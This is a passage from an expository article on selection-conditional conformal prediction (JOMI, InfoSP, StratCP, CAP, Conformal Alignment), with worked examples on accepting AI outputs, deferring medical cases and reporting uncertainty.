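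This reply is convincing when the cases have already been chosen for good reasons other than a short interval. If a budget allows 20 laboratory tests, a wide interval for one of the 20 molecules is useful information. The reply is less convincing when the short interval was the only reason for trusting the prediction. The hospital could drop every patient whose final interval exceeds five days, but that is a second selection, and JOMI's guarantee does not cover the patients who remain. Gazin and colleagues make the same point about the sets of Bao and colleagues. The hospital could treat both filters as one rule and run JOMI again, but the new intervals might also exceed five days.

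Gazin and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the cases and building their sets together. The user first defines which sets count as *informative*, for example intervals of at most five days or intervals that exclude the threshold. Their basic procedure, InfoSP, is equivalent to the following steps:

1. Build ordinary sets at error rate α and keep the units whose sets are informative.
2. Multiply α by the share of all test units that remain, and rebuild the sets at this stricter error rate.
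3. Drop the units whose sets are no longer informative.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no more units drop out, and report the sets that remain.

Suppose 60 of 100 patients have intervals at most five days long at α = 10%. The hospital lowers the error rate to 60% of 10%, or 6%, which lengthens the intervals so that only 50 patients still qualify. At 5%, 48 remain, and at 4.8% the same 48 still qualify. The hospital reports those 48 intervals.

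InfoSP keeps the FCR at or below α. If the informative sets are those that exclude the threshold, it also controls the FDR, because a selected unit can be a false discovery only if its prediction set excludes its true value. InfoSP applies the Benjamini–Hochberg step to a different p-value, the smallest error rate at which a unit's set becomes informative.

In return, the user gets fewer sets. The correction is severe when few cases qualify. If 20 of 2,000 molecules remain at α = 10%, each set needs an error rate of 0.1%, and a finite interval at that level requires at least 999 calibration cases. A second procedure, InfoSCOP, makes the correction less severe by using part of the calibration data to filter out unpromising cases from the test data and the remaining calibration data. In some of Gazin and colleagues' simulations, this filtering removed the cases with the largest errors, and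 the final intervals were narrower than uncorrected ones.

They also tested both procedures on photographs of birds, cats and dogs, with 5,000 calibration and 1,000 test images. When they reported only the informative sets from ordinary conformal prediction, the FCR was about 15%, above the 10% target. Both new procedures met the target and reported fewer sets, of similar average size. When the task was to report only sets that excluded "bird", InfoSP was too cautious, and InfoSCOP came closer to the permitted error rate.

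Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, try to recover more of the lost sets. They say it is still unclear how best to tune InfoSCOP's initial filter. For each case, their method decides whether to report a set and which one to report by weighing the value of a small set against a penalty for leaving out the true outcome.

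In one of their examples, a case has three possible classes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only sets of one or two classes count as informative. With a low penalty, the method reports only the most likely class. As the penalty rises, it switches to the two most likely classes, and eventually it reports nothing. The method uses the calibration data to set the penalty so that the FCR stays at or below α. In their classification experiments, this gave substantially higher power than the alternatives, where power means the number of correct sets, with smaller sets counting for more. The optimality result assumes that the model's probabilities are exactly right, but FCR control does not require this.

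InfoSP and InfoSCOP are also less general than JOMI, because they require every subset of an informative set to be informative. A hospital that wants to flag patients with intervals longer than five days could not use them, because a long interval contains short ones. JOMI handles this rule in the same way as a rule that flags short ones.

The methods also differ in that JOMI guarantees 90% coverage for a particular patient given that the hospital selected that patient, while control of the FCR does not. With JOMI, however, the hospital may have to accept an interval longer than the one that led it to trust the prediction.

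## Reporting uncertainty for AI outputs that are accepted, flagged or deferred

Jin and Ren tested JOMI on data about molecules and hospital patients, using small predictive models and no language models. The coverage theorem applies to any model, so it could also apply to AI-written answers or reports, but only where its conditions hold. Those conditions are harder to meet when the model keeps changing and human reviewers help decide which outputs get attention.

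The user of an AI output must decide whether to accept it without a human check. They may also want to know how far off the output could be, given the decision to accept it, flag it or defer the case to an expert. Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) helps with the decision to accept, and selection-conditional coverage describes the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

### Deciding which outputs to accept

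Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, applied conformal selection to generated text. "Alignment" here means only that an output meets a criterion the user has chosen, judged against a reference such as an expert's answer. A trivia answer was acceptable if it shared enough wording with a reference answer, and a chest X-ray report was acceptable if, according to an automated labeller, it agreed with a radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings.

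New outputs have no reference, so the user has to predict whether they are acceptable. The user splits the labelled outputs in two and trains a predictor on one part, with features such as how closely the model's repeated answers to the same question agree. Conformal selection then uses the other part as calibration data to decide which new outputs to accept. If the calibration and new outputs are exchangeable, the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of accepted outputs that are not acceptable, stays at or below the chosen level, however poor the predictor.

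The trivia experiments used two language models that are now very old, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, with 500 new questions per run. Over 500 runs, the FDR stayed within its target. A simpler approach, which asked the model for the probability that its answer was correct and accepted answers rated at 1 − α or higher, accepted too many wrong answers because the models were overconfident.

The number of accepted answers depended heavily on the model. At an FDR level of 5%, the method accepted almost nothing from OPT-13B but about half of LLaMA-2's good answers. Roughly three quarters of LLaMA-2's answers were good, so out of 500 questions the method would accept about 190 good answers and around 10 bad ones.

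Gui and colleagues found that a few hundred labelled outputs were enough for useful results, but that with very few, the procedure becomes all-or-nothing. In their setup, 500 labelled outputs leave 150 for calibration, so no conformal p-value can be smaller than 1/151. At an FDR level of 5% with 500 new outputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff reaches 1/151 only when at least 67 outputs pass, so the procedure accepts either none or at least 67.

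The guarantee also depends on how well the label measures acceptability. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that the automated X-ray labeller can disagree with human evaluation, and a yes-or-no label treats a report with three wrong findings the same as one with ten. In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) replace the label with any risk between 0 and 1 and limit the average risk per accepted output. If the risk is the share of the 14 findings that are wrong, a 5% limit allows an average of 0.7 wrong findings per accepted report.

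A doctor reading an accepted report might want a prediction set for the number of correct findings, which JOMI could in principle provide. Because reports are accepted by conformal selection, two reference sets per report should be enough to compute it.

### Acting on some patients and deferring the rest

StratCP, which Jin developed with Intae Moon and Marinka Zitnik, combines the two kinds of guarantee. It works with medical *foundation models*, large models trained on broad medical data that researchers then adapt to particular tasks. The team released a preprint in February 2026. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* explains the procedure:

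1. Use conformal selection to pick patients whose predictions are reliable enough for immediate action, with the FDR held at a chosen level such as 5%.
2. Defer the remaining patients to further tests or expert review, and give each one a prediction set of possible diagnoses. For survival times, give a lower bound instead.

Deferred patients tend to be the harder cases, so ordinary prediction sets could miss their true diagnoses too often. The sets for deferred patients use JOMI, according to the code documentation, mims-harvard's *StratCP*. Deferral takes the place of selection: a past patient enters the reference set if the rule would also have deferred that patient in the new patient's position. Whether the model's top diagnosis is correct affects the rule, so the software works out the reference set separately for each candidate diagnosis. The guarantee is

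P(Y ∈ C | patient deferred) ≥ 1 − α.

Patients selected for action get only the false discovery rate (FDR) guarantee. A 5% FDR does not mean that a given patient, once selected, has at most a 5% chance of a wrong diagnosis.

StratCP can also make the sets for deferred patients more useful to doctors. Ordinary sets add diagnoses in order of probability, which can group unrelated diseases. StratCP can instead favour clinically related diagnoses, such as those that share a treatment or are neighbouring stages of one disease. It then calibrates the reordered sets, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

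The team tested StratCP with two foundation models. RETFound analysed retinal images for diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and a set of 39 eye conditions. UNI analysed microscope slides of brain tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas and EBRAINS, two research collections, to predict tumour subtype, survival and mutations in the IDH genes, which help to classify the tumour. The permitted error rate was 5%. These were the main results for patients selected for action:

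| Task | StratCP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 39 eye conditions | 119.2 patients selected, FDR 4.8% | Ordinary conformal sets: 97.5 selected, FDR 4.0% |
| IDH-mutant tumours | FDR 4.6% | Ordinary conformal sets: FDR 9.6% |
| Survival of at least 18 months | 36.6 patients selected, 95.4% correct | Model's top prediction: 77.7% correct; ordinary conformal selection: 2.1 selected |

The ordinary conformal method accepts a diagnosis when it is the only one in the patient's prediction set, much as the naive shortlist of HIV molecules was chosen. This method was overcautious for the eye conditions, but its error rate for IDH mutations was almost double the limit. For deferred patients, Zitnik Lab reports that StratCP's prediction sets had valid coverage across the tasks.

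For some brain tumour patients, StratCP allowed a diagnosis from the stained slide alone, without molecular tests. In *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, Jin, Moon and Zitnik project that this would save about 8.7 laboratory days and $1,650 per case of one common type of glioblastoma, or $12.5 million a year in the United States. They list prospective trials as future work.

A rule can also have a low FDR and still make serious errors when a disease is rare. If 2% of patients have a disease, a rule that declares everyone healthy has an error rate of 2%, which is within a 5% limit, yet it misses every sick patient. StratCP can apply a separate limit to each diagnosis, so that a large number of correct "healthy" calls can't offset errors among the "sick" calls. But a 5% limit on the "healthy" calls would still allow this rule, so that limit would have to be far below 2%.

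A 2026 conference paper, also titled *Act or Defer*, focused on class-specific limits and applied StratCP to models of electronic health records. The tasks included predicting length of stay and pancreatic cancer. StratCP controlled the FDR for each class, and the gains were largest for rarer and higher-stakes classes.

### Outputs that arrive one at a time

StratCP and JOMI handle new cases in batches, but many AI systems produce outputs one at a time, and someone must decide about each before seeing the next. Bao, Huo and colleagues (2025) extend selection-conditional coverage to this setting in *CAP*. They assume that the true outcome of each case is known before the next case arrives, so the calibration data keep growing.

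When the rule selects a new case, CAP looks for comparable past cases. The method depends on how the rule uses the past:

- **Rules that compare a score with a summary of past scores**, such as their average. CAP uses the same swap as JOMI.
- **Rules that depend on the past only through earlier decisions**, such as a threshold that rises each time a case passes. CAP keeps a past case only if it passes today's rule and if certain earlier rules would have treated it and the new case alike.

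Sale and Ramdas's stricter strategy, which requires agreement on every earlier rule, never keeps more cases than CAP. Even so, CAP's intervals under the second kind of rule are sometimes infinitely long.

Bao and colleagues prove that, for independent draws from one population, CAP's coverage given selection is at least 1 − α at every point in time, for both kinds of rule. For rules based on earlier decisions, CAP also keeps the false coverage rate (FCR) at or below α throughout. In one simulated run with a 10% target, CAP's intervals missed 7.6% of selected cases and ordinary conformal intervals missed 21%. An older method that adjusts the error rate over time missed only 1.6%, but its intervals were far too wide.

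These guarantees fail if the population changes. Bao and colleagues therefore add a version that adjusts its error rate in response to its own mistakes. In its simplest form, each time the rule selects a case, the error rate for the new interval is

new rate = previous rate + γ(α − M),

where M is 1 if the previous selected case's interval missed and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 10% and γ at 0.032, a miss lowers the rate from 10% to about 7.1%, which widens the next interval. A success raises it to about 10.3%. The full version chooses among several values of γ according to how well each has performed.

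In simulations where the data changed over time, plain CAP missed too often, while the adaptive version kept its miss rate close to the 10% target. The results were similar for NVIDIA's share price volatility on days when the model predicted it would be high.

The adaptive version works under any change in the data, but its guarantee is weaker. With suitable settings, the FCR approaches α as the number of selected cases grows, but coverage can still be poor for long stretches. The proven limit on the error also shrinks slowly. With the values of γ in the simulations, which ran from 0.008 to 0.256, one term of that limit is 189 divided by the number of selected cases, so it is still five percentage points after 3,780 selections. The simulated results were much better than this worst case. The method also needs feedback on whether each selected output was correct, so it cannot adjust if nobody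 checks the outputs that users accept.

### What to report

The conditions of Jin and Ren's theorem suggest what anyone who reports a prediction set for a selected AI output should disclose. The list is an inference from those conditions, not a published standard:

- **The selection rule**, in a form that someone can rerun on swapped data. This includes the software version, any thresholds and any random choices.
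- **The labelled past outputs**, including how the analyst chose them and why they should be exchangeable with the new ones. Outputs that users complained about, for instance, are probably worse than average.
- **The event behind the guarantee.** Coverage given that the rule flagged an output is different from coverage given that it flagged this output and fewer than ten others, and both differ from an FDR or FCR limit.
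- **The size of the reference set**, because a set can meet its coverage target simply by including every possible answer.

Suppose a monitoring system flags the 1% of outputs whose risk score exceeds a fixed threshold, and a company has labelled 500 past outputs at random. The system would have flagged about five of those, and these are the reference cases. A finite bound at 90% coverage needs at least nine reference cases, and the chance of getting that many is about 7%. With five, the highest coverage level that allows a finite bound is 5/6, or 83%. To have a 95% chance of getting at least nine, the company would need to label about 1,440 outputs.

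The company can label fewer outputs if the threshold is fixed and the rule uses only information available before labelling. It can run the rule on its unlabelled past outputs and label only the ones the rule flags. If past and new outputs are independent draws from the same population, the flagged past outputs are exchangeable with a newly flagged one, so 20 labels would provide 20 reference cases. This does not work for rules such as conformal selection, whose selections depend on the outcomes of other calibration cases.

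With only nine reference cases, the bound is finite and equals the largest of their nine errors, but it isn't dependable. If the company keeps using it for later flagged outputs, there is about a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that its true coverage is below 80%, assuming the scores have no ties. The 90% guarantee is an average over all the sets of labelled outputs the company might have drawn, so readers need to know the size of the reference set to judge how far below 90% the coverage from a single set could fall.

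### Human judgement and model updates

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 deferred cases and forwards the 20 that seem most worrying, without recording why. JOMI can account for the deferral but not for the reviewer's choice. Building the reference set would require knowing whether the reviewer would have picked each past case if it had appeared in place of the forwarded one, and this can't be reconstructed without a record of how the reviewer chose. If 10 of the 100 prediction sets are wrong and the reviewer happens to pick all 10, half of the forwarded sets are wrong, even though coverage among the deferred cases is 90%.

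A written rule would solve this if the reviewer followed it consistently. Another option is to mix past cases, with their outcomes hidden, in with the new ones. That could work if the reviewer judged each case separately and by the same standard, but tiredness, memory of old cases or knowledge of which cases are new would undermine it.

A model update causes a different problem. If a company labels outputs in March and replaces the model in June, the March errors come from a model no longer in use. The new model may be more accurate overall and still make larger errors on the outputs the rule selects. Bao and colleagues likewise assume a fixed model for most of their theory, although their adaptive version allows updates but gives a weaker, long-run guarantee.

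The company could instead run the new model on the March inputs and label the new outputs. Labeling takes little work when a program can compare the outputs with stored reference answers, as in the trivia experiments, but much more when experts must judge each output again. The new model also must not have been trained on the March inputs, because its errors on them would then probably be smaller than its errors on new inputs.

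Even if the model hasn't changed, the March data may be out of date because users now ask different questions. Statisticians call it *covariate shift* when the mix of questions changes but the relationship between questions and correct answers does not. Bai and Jin extend their acceptance method to covariate shift, but JOMI's theorem does not cover it because the March cases and the new ones are no longer exchangeable.
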